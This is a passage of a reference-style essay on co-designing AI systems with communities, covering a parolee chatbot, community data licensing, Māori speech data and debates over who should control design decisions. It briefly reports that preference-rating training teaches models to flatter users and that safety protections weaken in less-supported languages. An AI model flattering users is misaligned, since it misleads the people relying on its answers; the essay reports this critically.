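# Whose values an AI system serves when it is designed with a community

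## What designing with a community means, and where values enter an AI system

People who build an AI system for a particular group, such as speakers of a minority language, disabled people or people leaving prison, can study the group and decide on its behalf, or they can make design decisions with its members, which is usually called co-design. Advocates of co-design argue that members know things outsiders do not, and that people who will live with a system ought to have a say in it. However, the builders usually keep control of the money, the software and the servers, so a co-designed system may still reflect their priorities instead of the group's. In what follows, "designers" means all the people who build, fund or run a system and so have that control. The "supported community" is the group the system exists to help, including members who don't use it.

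The Second Life Project in San Francisco is a small example of such a community. It brings together people who have returned from long prison terms, many of them life sentences, and others who live and organise alongside them. An organiser's funding application, written during the COVID-19 pandemic and published by MIT Solve as *The Second Life Project*, gives the membership as about 150. About 50 of those members had been in prison, and almost all of the 50 were still on parole. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which experiments with public input into AI, later worked with the community on a chatbot of its own.

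### What the members wanted

The main reason was confidentiality. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* reports that therapists employed by parole departments can relay conversations to parole agents, and that standard advice often puts people on parole at risk. The members wanted a place to ask questions they could not safely ask elsewhere. The chatbot's goal statement in the *Community Model Library* lists needs that an outsider might not have guessed. Ideas about gender and pronouns had changed while the members were in prison, and they wanted to ask about these changes without offending anyone. They also wanted advice on extreme isolation, the lack of touch, and post-incarceration syndrome, the psychological after-effects of long imprisonment.

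Before writing any rules, the project put two questions to existing chatbots. One came from a person on parole after a life sentence who wanted advice on reintegrating, and the other from a person on life parole facing a drink-driving charge. Claude and ChatGPT both gave boilerplate answers, close to what the parole department already told people. Two questions are a limited test, but the complaint was specific enough to act on. The community then wrote a constitution, meaning a written list of principles used to train or steer a language model. It called for a trauma-informed approach to post-incarceration syndrome and awareness of how dealings with parole officers work. It also required the chatbot to always prioritize legal counsel over contact with a parole officer.

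The fear behind that last rule has a basis, though the law protects parolees more than the goal statement suggests. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Supervised Person Handbook* (2025) lists the behavioural health team among those who assist the parole agent. The organiser's application on MIT Solve describes therapists who all required some waiver of confidentiality as a condition of treatment. But in *People v. Gonzales* (2013), the Supreme Court of California held that a trial court had violated the privilege between therapist and patient by letting prosecutors see records of therapy that a man attended as a condition of parole, and by letting his therapist testify about what he said there. The Supreme Court also judged the error harmless and let the man's indefinite commitment as a sexually violent predator stand, so a parolee has good reason to ring a lawyer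 first.

### For, with and by

A parole department that writes a handbook for the people it supervises is designing *for* them. Most commercial software is designed the same way. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle for recommender systems, the software that suggests songs, products or news. The designers spot an opportunity, try out ideas on existing data, perhaps show an early version to a few users, and then test the product on live traffic. Users mainly evaluate other people's ideas, and they can give only the kinds of feedback that the designers have provided for.

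Designing *with* a community means that its members make some of the decisions. For the Second Life chatbot, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) supplied the framework and the software, and the members supplied the principles. The goal statement calls the members "they", while the description in CIP's *Community Model Library* starts in the third person and then switches to "we". Somebody has to turn a conversation into a specification, and the pronouns alone don't show how much that person decided, since an organiser may simply have typed up what members said.

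The project's houses are a better example of design *by* a community than its chatbot. Residents run the houses without staff and settle matters by consensus in house meetings, although the organiser recalls stepping in to mediate when someone brought alcohol into a house that was meant to be sober. For the chatbot to belong to the members in the same way, they would have had to choose the underlying model, direct the software work and be able to switch the chatbot off.

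The rules mix values, preferences and knowledge. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) takes a working definition from the literature on technology design, in which a value is what is important to people in their lives, especially in matters of ethics. Not losing one's freedom for speaking candidly is a value. Wanting personal answers instead of boilerplate is a preference, which matters less and which a member might trade away. The claim that parole therapists report to parole agents is a piece of knowledge, and it may be true in one county but not in another. The rule "Lawyer before parole officer" combines the value with the knowledge. If California made parole therapy fully confidential, members could still hold the value, but they would lose part of the reason for the rule.

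Separating factual questions from values helps settle who can correct whom. A lawyer may tell the members that they have the law of privilege wrong, but has no comparable standing to tell them that they care too much about staying out of prison. CIP says that outside expert panels would have been unlikely to find the rule about legal counsel. That may be too strong, since any parole attorney could have proposed it, but a panel of AI experts might well not have included one.

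### Aligned with whom

Researchers use the word "alignment" for the fit between what an AI system does and the values or intentions it is supposed to follow. Gabriel and Ghazavi trace the concern that the two may not match to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that when we give a purpose to a machine whose operation we cannot easily interrupt, we had better be sure it is the purpose we really want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has since described misalignment as giving machines, perhaps inadvertently, objectives that imperfectly match our own. Much technical work tries to close that gap, and Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that most of it assumes one person and one machine.

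When more than one person is involved, Wiener's "we" has to be specified. A chatbot that follows the parole department's aims might urge the parolee with the drink-driving charge to report promptly and fully to the agent. One that follows the members' constitution sends the parolee to a lawyer. A third, built by a company anxious about liability, might recommend only "a qualified professional". Each could be perfectly aligned with somebody, so calling a system aligned is incomplete without naming the people whose values it follows. Gabriel and Ghazavi accordingly treat the question of who has the right to choose the values as separate from the question of how to encode them.

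### Where values get in

Values enter an AI system at many points, most of them before or after anyone consults the community. The earliest is the decision to build. Gabriel and Ghazavi want technologists to consider at the outset whether to develop a technology at all, because each later choice narrows the range of the next. Communities seldom have a say in that decision. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) studied 80 projects and found none in which participants could rule out AI as the answer. The Second Life case shows how a non-AI remedy can be lost. In the application on MIT Solve, the organiser proposed to solve the confidentiality problem with an in-house team trained in both therapy and law, so that attorney-client privilege would protect what members told them. A constitution could not give a chatbot's conversations that protection, though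 it could make the chatbot recommend a lawyer.

How designers frame the problem matters almost as much. A better chatbot is a sensible response if members lack good answers, but if the problem is that what they say in parole therapy isn't kept confidential, the terms of therapy need to change. CIP had asked its partner communities to shape personal chatbots through a list of principles, and it later noticed that people often produce abstract values before concrete needs. It is easy to propose "be respectful" as a principle, but it takes longer to work out how to respectfully answer a man who is forty years out of date on pronouns, and a process that begins with principles may never get to that question.

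Values that nobody stated can enter an AI system through its data. Gabriel and Ghazavi give the example of criminal justice, where historically compromised records have led to racially biased parole recommendations. A chatbot doesn't score people, but it learns from text, and agencies have presumably published more advice about parole than parolees have. That may be part of why Claude and ChatGPT sounded like the parole department.

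A community's project also tends to start from a base model, a general-purpose model that another organisation, usually a company, has already trained. Divya Siddarth, CIP's director, said on the podcast Computer Says Maybe that the community models were built on top of existing ones. The members' rules are therefore added to a system that already reflects its maker's choices. Anthropic, for example, trained its model Claude on a constitution of its own. When members of the American public drew up another through online deliberation, the two shared only about half their values. A base model can also have traits that its maker didn't choose. Siddarth described how companies show people two answers and record which they like better. People tend to pick the flattering answer, so training on these ratings teaches the model to flatter. Communities can do little about the base model directly. Elmqvist,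 Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, argue that the cost of training such models is a barrier no community process can realistically overcome, and they look for influence in the adaptations that others build on top.

A constitution affects an AI system through the system's instructions or training objective. Somebody must translate its sentences into specific behavior. "Awareness of parole officer dynamics" might mean a warning in every answer, or a warning only when the user mentions an appointment. If the community members have not said which, the programmer will choose for them or the behavior will depend on the base model.

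Evaluation then determines what counts as success. Ekstrand and colleagues list clicks, time spent and purchases among the usual measures for recommender systems. Time spent would be a misleading measure for a chatbot serving isolated people, because a long conversation might mean that the advice was good or that the user had nobody else to talk to. Releasing the system involves further choices about who can use it, what it costs, where the conversations are stored and who can read them. For someone on parole, where the conversations are stored could matter more than every principle in the constitution. After release, every revision or change of base model reopens choices that the members may have thought were settled. The CIP library lists the Second Life model as version 3.

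### How much say participants get

The demand that users share in such choices predates AI systems of this kind. In the late 1970s, Elmqvist and colleagues recount, researchers joined Scandinavian trade unions in projects on workplace computers, which threatened to replace skilled workers or strip the skill from their jobs. Designers learned how the work was done, and workers learned what the technology could do. Participatory design grew out of these projects and treats having a say in technology as a matter of power and democratic right. Co-design is closely related, but Delgado and colleagues note that it typically lacks the explicitly political component and concentrates on particular products. Young (2025) argues in *Participatory AI?* that participatory design has itself drifted in that direction, and now often serves to improve existing products for their users, with few openings to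 change a system's premise and little attention to other people it affects.

Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation is still a common way to describe how much power people have in a process. Informing and consulting people are on its lower rungs, partnership and delegated control are higher, and citizen control is at the top. The important distinction is between being heard and making the decision, because an agency can consult residents for months and then do what it had planned.

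Delgado and colleagues draw on Arnstein and others to describe four modes of participation in AI design. Designers *consult* people when they collect their preferences, for instance by asking them to rank policies. They *include* people when they have them deliberate about policy options that someone else has defined. They *collaborate* with people when participants help create the candidate designs from which a selection is then made. Participants *own* the process when they shape the procedure as well as the outcome, for example by helping to set the research questions and methods. The modes are descriptive, and Delgado and colleagues do not claim that every project should aim for ownership. They pair the modes with questions about why people participate, who they are, how they participate and, above all, what is "on the table".

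That last question makes it hard to give a whole project one label. In the Second Life case, the members proposed principles and voted on them, which is at least collaboration on the instructions, but the voting method came ready-made with CIP's framework. A community can therefore write an entire constitution without having any say in how its contributions will count.

### Designer capture and a test for it

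Designer capture happens when a process described as shared produces a system that follows the designers' aims where these differ from the community's. It does not happen when a parole department openly writes its own handbook, because the department has not claimed to share the work, or when designers and community want the same thing. Capture can happen without bad faith. Delgado and colleagues report earlier criticism that practitioners find it hard to put aside their own idea of what the design should be, and that some processes let people choose only among options fixed in advance, which critics call "pseudo-participation".

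Designers who keep quiet to avoid capture can't help the members, so they need a legitimate way to give advice. Suppose a lawyer on the design team objects to the rule about parole officers. Some parole conditions require a person to report certain events (the man in *Gonzales* had agreed to report any contact with a minor, accidental or not), and a delay to find a lawyer could itself be a violation. If the lawyer explains this to the members and they decide whether to amend the rule or keep it, the team has advised them. But the team has overruled them if a programmer quietly softens the rule to "contact your lawyer or your parole officer" because the funder is nervous. The softer wording might be wiser, but the two cases differ in whether the members knew the reason for the change and could refuse it.

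Capture is hard to see from the finished product, which may look the same whether designers listened or happened to agree. The test used here, which was devised for this reference and is not an established measure, is whether the system would have come out differently if the community had wanted something different. For the Second Life constitution, the answer is probably yes. If the members had agreed that the parole officer should be called first, the constitution would have included that. For the decision to build, the answer looks more like no. Members who wanted a confidential human listener could have declined the chatbot, but no vote on principles would have replaced it with one.

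A system must pass the test to count as designed with a community. If the result would have been the same whatever the members wanted, their participation does not explain it, however well it suits them. Passing is not enough, because the members may be mistaken about the law, a confident few may have spoken for everyone, or the designers may have shaped the members' wishes before recording them. A system can also follow a community's wishes and still be of little use to it, as CIP found when the groups that had written constitutions made little use of the chatbots.

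Nobody can rerun a project with a different community to apply the test, so the evidence has to come from records of times when members asked for something the designers did not want, and of what the designers then did. A project in which the two sides never disagreed provides very little evidence.

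## The view that the community should own and control the system

If designers can set aside what a community asks for, one remedy is to give the community authority over the system. Advocates of community control want the community a system is meant to support to decide whether to build it, what it should do, who may use its data and when to switch it off. With that authority, the members of the Second Life Project could have turned down their chatbot and spent the money on the team trained in therapy and law that their organiser had proposed.

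### Why influence might not be enough

The argument starts from who is harmed when a system goes wrong. If a chatbot gives bad advice about parole, the user may go back to prison, while the programmer only has to fix a bug. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw on democratic theory to argue that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and they claim a "Right to AI" for communities as well as individuals. They call this a power right, meaning an entitlement to help set a system's objectives, its data practices and the risks it may run. It goes further than a right to an explanation or to contest an automated decision.

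Disability activists made a similar demand long before. South African activists were using the slogan "Nothing about us without us" in the early 1990s, and James Charlton used it as the title of his 1998 book on disability and oppression. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) made part of the demand a legal duty for governments, which must closely consult disabled people, and involve them through their own organisations, when making decisions that concern them. Taken literally, though, the slogan means that disabled people should take part in decisions or at most hold a veto, which is less than ownership. A system can also affect people outside the group it is meant to help. One that helps parolees, for example, may matter to their families and to people they have harmed. Bearing the consequences therefore supports a claim to share in the decision,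 and the claim grows stronger as the effects concentrate on one group.

Advocates add that the group knows things outsiders don't. The principles of the Design Justice Network, which Sasha Costanza-Chock discusses in the book *Design Justice* (2020), treat everyone as an expert on their own lived experience and the designer as a facilitator. They also commit designers to work towards outcomes that communities lead and control. In *Terms of Care*, for example, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) helped three disability organisations write licences for photograph collections that AI developers could use. An American organisation of people with dwarfism barred all pharmaceutical use, including medical research, which an outside ethicist would probably have listed among the good uses. The organisation had long opposed requests to use its materials to market corrective treatments, and its licence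 states that "we do not wish to be altered or changed".

Knowledge of this kind justifies careful listening, but perhaps nothing more, since a designer who asked the right question could have written the same ban. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue in *Beyond Participatory AI* that listening does not remove what political philosophers call "domination", arbitrary power that puts one person at the mercy of another's will. A benevolent dictator may treat people well for decades, but they have no guarantee that this will continue. Maas and Moreno Inglés see a milder form of domination in AI design, where developers choose whom to invite, decide which suggestions are relevant and can exclude a participant at any moment. People who were never invited have no way in. Participation on these terms leaves the distribution of power unchanged.

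Advocates argue that the community must hold authority over the system even when a project passes the counterfactual test. Suppose a company would have changed its chatbot if the members had asked. A new manager or a smaller budget could suddenly end that willingness, and the members could do nothing about it.

The argument so far does not show that the community should own the system, because enforceable rights can make power less arbitrary without any transfer of property. A tenant with a secure lease, for example, does not own the flat, but the landlord cannot evict them on a whim. The case for ownership also requires the claim that legal rights won't hold up for long against those who control the money and the machines. Maas and Moreno Inglés make this claim, arguing that markets and the ownership of productive assets keep reproducing the imbalance between developers and everyone else.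 The claim is empirical, and they support it mainly with political theory and with evidence of how few companies dominate AI investment.

In Indigenous data governance, Indigenous peoples claim authority over data about their people, lands and languages because they have a right to govern themselves, so they need not first show that outsiders would misuse the data. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They were meant to complement the FAIR principles, under which researchers make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. For example, before making recordings of a language easy for anyone to reuse, as FAIR recommends, a linguist who also follows CARE finds out whether the speakers' people want anyone to reuse them and who would benefit.

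Mushkani and colleagues extend a version of this argument to everyone. They argue that people produce data together through social life, so they should manage and own the data together. The argument works best for a bounded collection, such as recordings of one language. A general-purpose model learns from the writing of an enormous number of people, and no single community's share would be large enough to justify controlling the whole model.

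### Powers that designers could not withdraw

Maas and Moreno Inglés want participation to have "teeth", and they look first to the law. They point out that the European Union's AI Act uses soft wording about involving stakeholders. Providers should involve them "when relevant" in choosing how to manage risks, and organisations that deploy high-risk systems "could" involve them when assessing the system's impact. This wording makes it easy for a company to decide that it never needs to involve them.

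A law could hardly list the right participants for every case, since even two hospitals in one country may diagnose and treat patients differently. Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore propose that the law require an independent person or body, with training in the work, to join the design process. That person or body would suggest whom to include and check that developers consider what they hear. Developers would have to disclose what input they received and how they used it, and participants could contest the result.

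Under this proposal, the programmer who quietly softens the Second Life rule about calling a lawyer first would have to disclose the change, and members could take their objections to someone outside the design team. They would still have no right to decide. Maas and Moreno Inglés themselves count being able to refuse a system among the conditions of real control, and a check on how developers handle suggestions does not give members that ability.

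Public bodies can also influence a system by declining to buy it. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) applies this idea to cities that use AI to plan streets and public spaces. Residents would be entitled, at minimum, to notice that a system is in use, documents they can understand, real power in the decision and a route for complaints. The city would ban some practices outright, and its contracts with suppliers would set rules for audits, data practices and when a system must be reapproved or ended. But the contracts belong to the city. A group of parolees, which buys nothing on that scale, would have to persuade the council to bargain on its behalf.

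Ownership would put the assets themselves in the community's hands. Maas and Moreno Inglés describe several forms it could take:

- In a platform cooperative, an idea of Trebor Scholz's, workers and other stakeholders own the digital platform they depend on.
- James Muldoon's "platform socialism" would spread ownership over local, regional, national and global associations, with each asset at the smallest level that can manage it.
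- Decentralised autonomous organisations use blockchain software to run members' votes and keep a record of decisions.

Choksi and colleagues discuss two forms of community control that cover only data. In a data trust, a trustee holds data for other people and must act in their interests. In a data cooperative, the members pool their data and decide together who may use them. Both need money, staff and legal support that small organisations rarely have, and European data protection law does not currently let people give a trustee their rights to move or erase their data. A licence is cheaper. Choksi and colleagues chose to work on licences because an organisation can attach one to a dataset immediately.

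Mushkani and colleagues put data trusts and cooperatives at the top of their own version of Arnstein's ladder, above consumer choice, company-led consultation and government control. Experts would still have a role. In medicine or aviation, for instance, the community would set the values and objectives, and specialists would guide the technical details. The community would also help decide when to involve specialists, a change from the usual practice of letting experts decide when to consult the community.

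### What communities hold in practice

A community can own its data without owning a model, or write a licence without being able to stop a project, so it helps to ask what the community owns and controls in each case.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has more control than most communities because it holds the data, the licence and a model, and can refuse a particular user. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading sentences aloud, and in ten days it had about 300 hours of speech, which it used to train its own speech recognition software. Te Hiku publishes its work under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori concept of guardianship. It regards itself as the guardian of the data, not their owner, decides who may use them, and wants any benefit to return to the people they came from. It turned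 down ordinary open licences because large companies have the most money and engineers to exploit data that anyone may use. Mushkani and colleagues include Māori data sovereignty among their nine examples of participatory AI and list controlled data sharing and community-led technology among its results.

Sandusky (2024) describes Data Communities for Inclusion, a network that the Canadian research organisation CIFAR funded for three years. The network built a public toolkit based on the experience of the Self-Employed Women's Association, a federation of cooperatives owned by women in India's informal economy. One report in the toolkit describes advice centres that two cooperatives of women farmers ran together. During the pandemic, the centres added WhatsApp to their existing local channels, which reduced some of the disruption for members.

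The farmers own the cooperatives, but WhatsApp belongs to Meta, and Sandusky mentions no dataset, licence or AI model that the farmers hold. The case is better evidence about institutions than about AI. A cooperative already has members and a way of making joint decisions, so it wouldn't have to create these before deciding on an AI system. In 2024 the network moved to what Sandusky calls a self-sustaining model, and it plans to grow through its members' own work.

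A Microsoft Research project is documented in much more detail. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers built the Community Library Creator, a prototype that lets a disability community assemble images that show it as it wants others to see it. They worked for three months with three non-profits. Two were Kenyan, one for people with visual impairments and one for people of short stature, and the third was the American dwarfism organisation. A project lead from each non-profit spent three days a week on the work, consulting members and assembling a library of 400 photographs with notes on why each was a good representation. The leads also rated about 300 AI-generated images for each community.

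The organisations made real decisions about content. The American project lead, for example, said she would still want some AI images to show strangers staring at people with dwarfism, because that was true to life and part of the community's history. How far a project lead can speak for thousands of members is a separate problem.

Microsoft made other decisions itself. It chose the two kinds of disability because its internal tests had found image generators especially poor at depicting them. It gave the library a balanced structure, with roughly five themes, four sub-themes in each and 20 pictures per sub-theme, because that suited training and testing models. The structure was awkward for organisations trying to represent 42 tribes or more than 400 types of dwarfism, and Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that it influenced how the communities defined themselves. The prototype stored its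 data on Microsoft's cloud. Under its contract, each organisation received money for its time and was asked to publish the finished dataset for others to use.

The licences therefore came after the request to publish. Choksi and colleagues gave the project leads a worksheet with two starting points from Creative Commons, a family of standard copyright licences. Under the permissive one, anybody may do anything with the images. Under the other, CC BY-SA, people may adapt and even sell them if they credit the source and share their adaptations on the same terms. All three leads chose CC BY-SA, and then added conditions:

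| Organisation | Conditions it added |
|---|---|
| Kenyan, visual impairment | No remixing or modification; no pornography, defamation or surveillance |
| Kenyan, short stature | Broad use allowed, but no facial recognition, policing or military use, discriminatory profiling or re-identification |
| American, dwarfism | No use in media or by for-profit organisations; no pharmaceutical or entertainment use |

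Some of these conditions conflict with the underlying licence, CC BY-SA, which permits adaptation and commercial use, so a company could ask which text prevails. Enforcement is a bigger worry. The project lead from the visual impairment organisation asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would follow them, and whether the data's owner or Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, would have to monitor compliance. A copyright licence also binds a developer only where the law requires permission, and lawyers still dispute whether training a model requires it.

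The three organisations hold their data and the wording of their licences, but no model. Thieme and colleagues leave to future work the question of how the libraries can best improve an image generator, and Choksi and colleagues leave open whether platforms will take up the licences. The organisations also had limited power to stop. The American project lead explored whether developers could be required to ask permission before getting access. But an organisation that decided to keep its photographs private after learning about the risks would have had to go back on what it had agreed to.

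### Owning the data and renting the rest

Even a community that owns its data may have to rent the base model and computing power and hire outside engineers. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that this is a serious problem. Several of the analyses they cite treat computing power as the key asset in AI, and they report that deals by Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. A cooperative that owns 400 photographs or 300 hours of speech does little to change this concentration. Te Hiku itself trained later versions of its speech recognition on chips from the American company Nvidia.

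Mushkani's work in Montréal shows some of what a community can do with a model it does not own. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped to define what makes a public space inclusive, and the project collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. Mushkani used these to adapt Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. When residents later judged the results, they preferred the adapted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. The adaptation helped where residents had a preference, but in more than half of the judgements they had none. The organisations also had no say in how the original model was built or what it had learned.

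Outside money also brings outside priorities. Mushkani and colleagues observe that communities without their own resources may depend on programmes that have other aims. They also report that, in machine translation for African languages, outsiders repackaged some of the community's work as a commodity. The argument about arbitrary power also applies to suppliers. If a supplier can raise its price, alter the model or cut off access at will, the community depends on the supplier as it once depended on the designer. Downloading a model removes part of that risk because the maker cannot alter or withdraw the copy, but somebody still has to pay for the machines and an engineer.

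Advocates can reply that a partial owner can still refuse. Refusing requires no engineers or computing power, and a community that holds recordings nobody else has can turn down a bad offer or hold out for better terms. The power to refuse would also be a real change from the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, where participants could not rule out AI. If members' objections keep their data out of the system, their wishes have made a difference, whatever the designers wanted.

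How much difference it makes for a community to own its data depends on whether the developer can get similar material elsewhere. Te Hiku refused to give its recordings to large technology companies, but OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech recognition model, on audio from the web that included Māori speech. People at Te Hiku objected publicly that this repeated the history of colonisation. Their refusal protected their own archive but did not stop another company from building a system for their language.

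Refusal can also leave a community worse off. If the American organisation had withheld its photographs, image generators would have kept learning about dwarfism from whatever was on the web, which was the problem its members wanted to solve. A veto would let them keep their pictures away from a drug company or a film studio, but to get a better image generator they would still need a company willing to use the pictures on their terms.

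## The view that designers should keep the final decision

Many organisations that build AI for a community consult its members but make the final decisions themselves. They may, for example, ask parolees what they fear or farmers which words they use. Defenders of this approach argue that sharing decisions more widely costs too much, and that designers understand the technology and are accountable for any harm it causes.

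### What more participation costs

The fullest argument about the burdens of participation comes from Himmelreich (2022), a philosopher who doesn't want engineers to rule. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, he opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. People still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means, as Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) observe in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. Himmelreich does not object to democratic control, and he wants to improve the democratic quality of administration, meaning the agencies and officials that carry out collective decisions. Maas and Moreno Inglés describe him as favouring a deliberative approach to governing AI.

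Participation takes money and time, and Himmelreich warns that it can also lead to worse-informed decisions. In Microsoft's project on disability images, each project lead gave about 39 working days, and that covered only photographs, ratings and licences. A group without a grant could hardly spare anyone for that long. Himmelreich adds that these demands create injustices, presumably because people with free time get heard more than people with two jobs. He also expects public participation to have moral blind spots. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) raises a similar worry about the burden on citizens and proposes indirect democratic oversight instead. But it also suggests that AI could reduce this burden by making it easier for people to contest a decision or deliberate with one another.

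High costs do not settle the matter, since elections and juries are expensive too. Himmelreich therefore asks when a decision needs the kind of legitimacy that would justify paying for participation. As Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct the argument, there are three conditions that can create this need:

- Coercion, as when a state makes people pay tax.
- Pervasive impact, as when an institution shapes most of a person's opportunities.
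- A shared cooperative scheme, to which people contribute and whose benefits they divide, such as public insurance.

Himmelreich argues that AI as such creates none of the conditions that would call for participation, such as coercion or pervasive effects. A court that buys software to help with sentencing could already send people to prison, so the coercion comes from the court. Similarly, he attributes pervasive effects to the social structures in which people use AI. He concludes that the general call for participation in AI rests on weak grounds.

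He also objects that new forms of participation would duplicate existing governance, and that they are the wrong response to the injustices that make people call for them. The second objection has some force for small minorities. If everyone who used an image generator could vote on how it depicts dwarfism, people with dwarfism would lose any vote in which the others disagreed with them. But this is a much stronger argument against giving everyone a say than against giving one to the group concerned.

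If Himmelreich is right, designers of many systems have no general duty to share their decisions. It does not follow that they decide well.

### What designers know

Designers can sometimes tell that a model will fail in ways its users would not notice. Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, studied eight projects in health, education, farming and law across seven countries and 18 languages. They interviewed ten AI developers and seven domain experts who told the developers what users needed. One healthcare developer explained that a model's protections against dangerous requests can break down outside the languages it handles best. The model may also miss a reference to suicide if the speaker uses a local metaphor. A user who asks only ordinary questions would have no reason to suspect either problem.

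Another project, which the study calls ReadAI, tests how well children read aloud in Hindi and Marathi. Ordinary speech recognition software fills in what a speaker probably meant, so it misses the mistakes a reading test needs to catch. The developers knew this and made their software rely more on the sound itself. Parents could have asked for a tool that catches mistakes, but few would have known why existing software misses them. But the same team also ran into a problem that any teacher could probably have warned them about. They first recorded children with noise-cancelling microphones, then found that real assessments took place in noisy surroundings and had to collect the recordings again.

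Technical knowledge is most useful for deciding when a system is reliable enough to use. PROMPTS, a service that answers mothers' health questions by text message in several African countries, sends medical questions to human experts and lets a language model handle the rest. The model could reply directly in Swahili, which it handled well, but helpdesk staff checked its Hausa replies until the developers trusted them. The mothers couldn't know how often the model made mistakes in Hausa, although they could say how long they were willing to wait for an answer.

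Delay can also harm people who are waiting for a service. The developers of PROMPTS trained their own model because commercial ones barely supported some of the languages they needed. One developer said that waiting a year might have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers. A year of consultation would have carried the same risk.

Even so, these examples do not support giving engineers control. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues found that human resources mattered more for safe and effective systems than technical expertise alone. Domain experts and field staff read logs, relayed complaints and corrected the information the systems relied on. For instance, when the Indian state of Rajasthan introduced a payment for families with a baby girl, an AI assistant for community health workers could not answer questions about it. The domain experts noticed the problem from the logs and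 users' feedback, and added information about the policy.

### Who made the trade-offs

Some choices in these projects looked technical but also determined whether the farmers or the service had to adapt. VetBot, a small service for farmers in India, could not recognise several words for fever that farmers in Tamil Nadu used. Its developers added the words to the model's instructions, but the list kept growing, and the project eventually asked farmers to use "standard Tamil". FarmerChat, a larger service with more money, had a similar problem with Bhojpuri-speaking farmers in Bihar. Its team worked with experts on a glossary that converted common Bhojpuri words into Hindi before the model processed them.

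A developer is the right person to estimate what a glossary costs. But whether farmers should change how they speak to save that money is a question of values, and a developer's training gives them no special authority to answer it. In VetBot's case, the budget largely determined the outcome. If the farmers had objected strongly, their only option would probably have been to stop using the service.

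Sometimes a government had the last word, rather than the developers or the users. Andhra Pradesh promotes natural farming, and its agricultural guidelines bind farmers, so FarmerChat draws its advice there only from the state's documents. A farmer who wanted to compare natural methods with a chemical pesticide would have to ask elsewhere. This fits Himmelreich's point about duplication, because an elected government had already decided the matter and farmers can vote against it. But an election covers many issues at once, and a farmer who supports the government may still want to know about the pesticide.

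The teams' choice of what to work on shows most clearly what can go wrong when designers decide alone. They worked systematically on accuracy and obviously dangerous answers, but gave no attention to subtler biases about culture, caste and identity because they lacked time and money. People who face caste discrimination might have given that work higher priority, but their participation would not have increased the budget and could have used up some of it.

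Varuvel Dennison and colleagues did not interview any users, so the interviews cannot show what users would have chosen. Two of the four researchers had helped to build three of the eight systems, although neither took part in the interviews. The sample included only systems already in use, so it provides little evidence about projects that designers misjudged so badly that nobody adopted them.

### Who answers for harm

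Designers also have a claim to the final decision because they may be held responsible for a bad one. In CataractBot, an assistant for eye patients in India, doctors review every message before the patient receives it. A doctor who approves dangerous advice can face a malpractice claim or lose the right to practise, while a patient who helped choose the assistant's tone faces neither risk. Organisations also have legal duties. ReadAI, for example, must obtain parents' consent under India's 2023 data protection law before it uses children's voices. The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

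It would be unfair to hold a company liable for a feature that it had warned against and had no power to refuse. This is a reason to make whoever has the final decision liable for it, but that need not be the designers. A cooperative that ran its own assistant, for example, would take on both the control and the liability.

A designer who answers to courts and funders doesn't necessarily answer to the supported community. The duty to answer covers only some kinds of harm, and the farmers whom VetBot could not understand probably had no legal claim against anyone. Liability can even make a service less useful, since a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to give a parolee the same boilerplate that the parole department gives.

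### Whether people can opt out

Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is expensive and that not everyone should take part in designing every system, but they want representatives of the affected groups to share in the decisions. They disagree with Himmelreich about whether AI coerces people and has pervasive effects of its own, and they say little about his third condition, which concerns cooperative schemes.

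On coercion, Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that people in modern societies cannot avoid AI, because hospitals, banks and courts have built it into their work and a person who refused to deal with any of them could hardly live a normal life. They concede that one application alone creates no new coercion, but argue that the whole arrangement is coercive. Their reply is therefore a good reason to give the public a say in how far courts and hospitals rely on AI, but a weaker reason to give users a vote on the wording of a particular chatbot's instructions.

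Their reply on pervasive impact works better for a single system. They argue that nobody can separate a tool's effects from its social setting, because designers build values into it and its use then reinforces those values. For example, if the makers of software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud set a low threshold for suspicion, the agency using it will catch more fraud but also delay more honest claimants. As Himmelreich would point out, the agency could already delay payments before it bought the software. But the threshold now determines who waits, and whoever sets it makes a choice about fairness.

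Some philosophers would still judge a system designed with a community purely by its results. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, cite Holm's argument that accuracy and fairness fully explain the legitimacy of an algorithm used for referral decisions. On that view, whoever can make the tool most accurate and fair has the best claim to design it. But people disagree about what counts as fair, and a designer must choose a definition before measuring fairness.

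Wielinga and Buijsman hold that people have a claim to be heard even when hearing them does not improve the result, because listening is part of treating them as equals. They discuss an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) with an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not make the results seem fairer to participants, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the results may have seemed fairer because participants tried the alternatives and realised that the original division was the best available, rather than because they had a say. Since few groups changed the division, sharing the final decision may alter the result less than designers fear, at least in a small group that can meet to discuss it.

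### An optional assistant and a benefits tool

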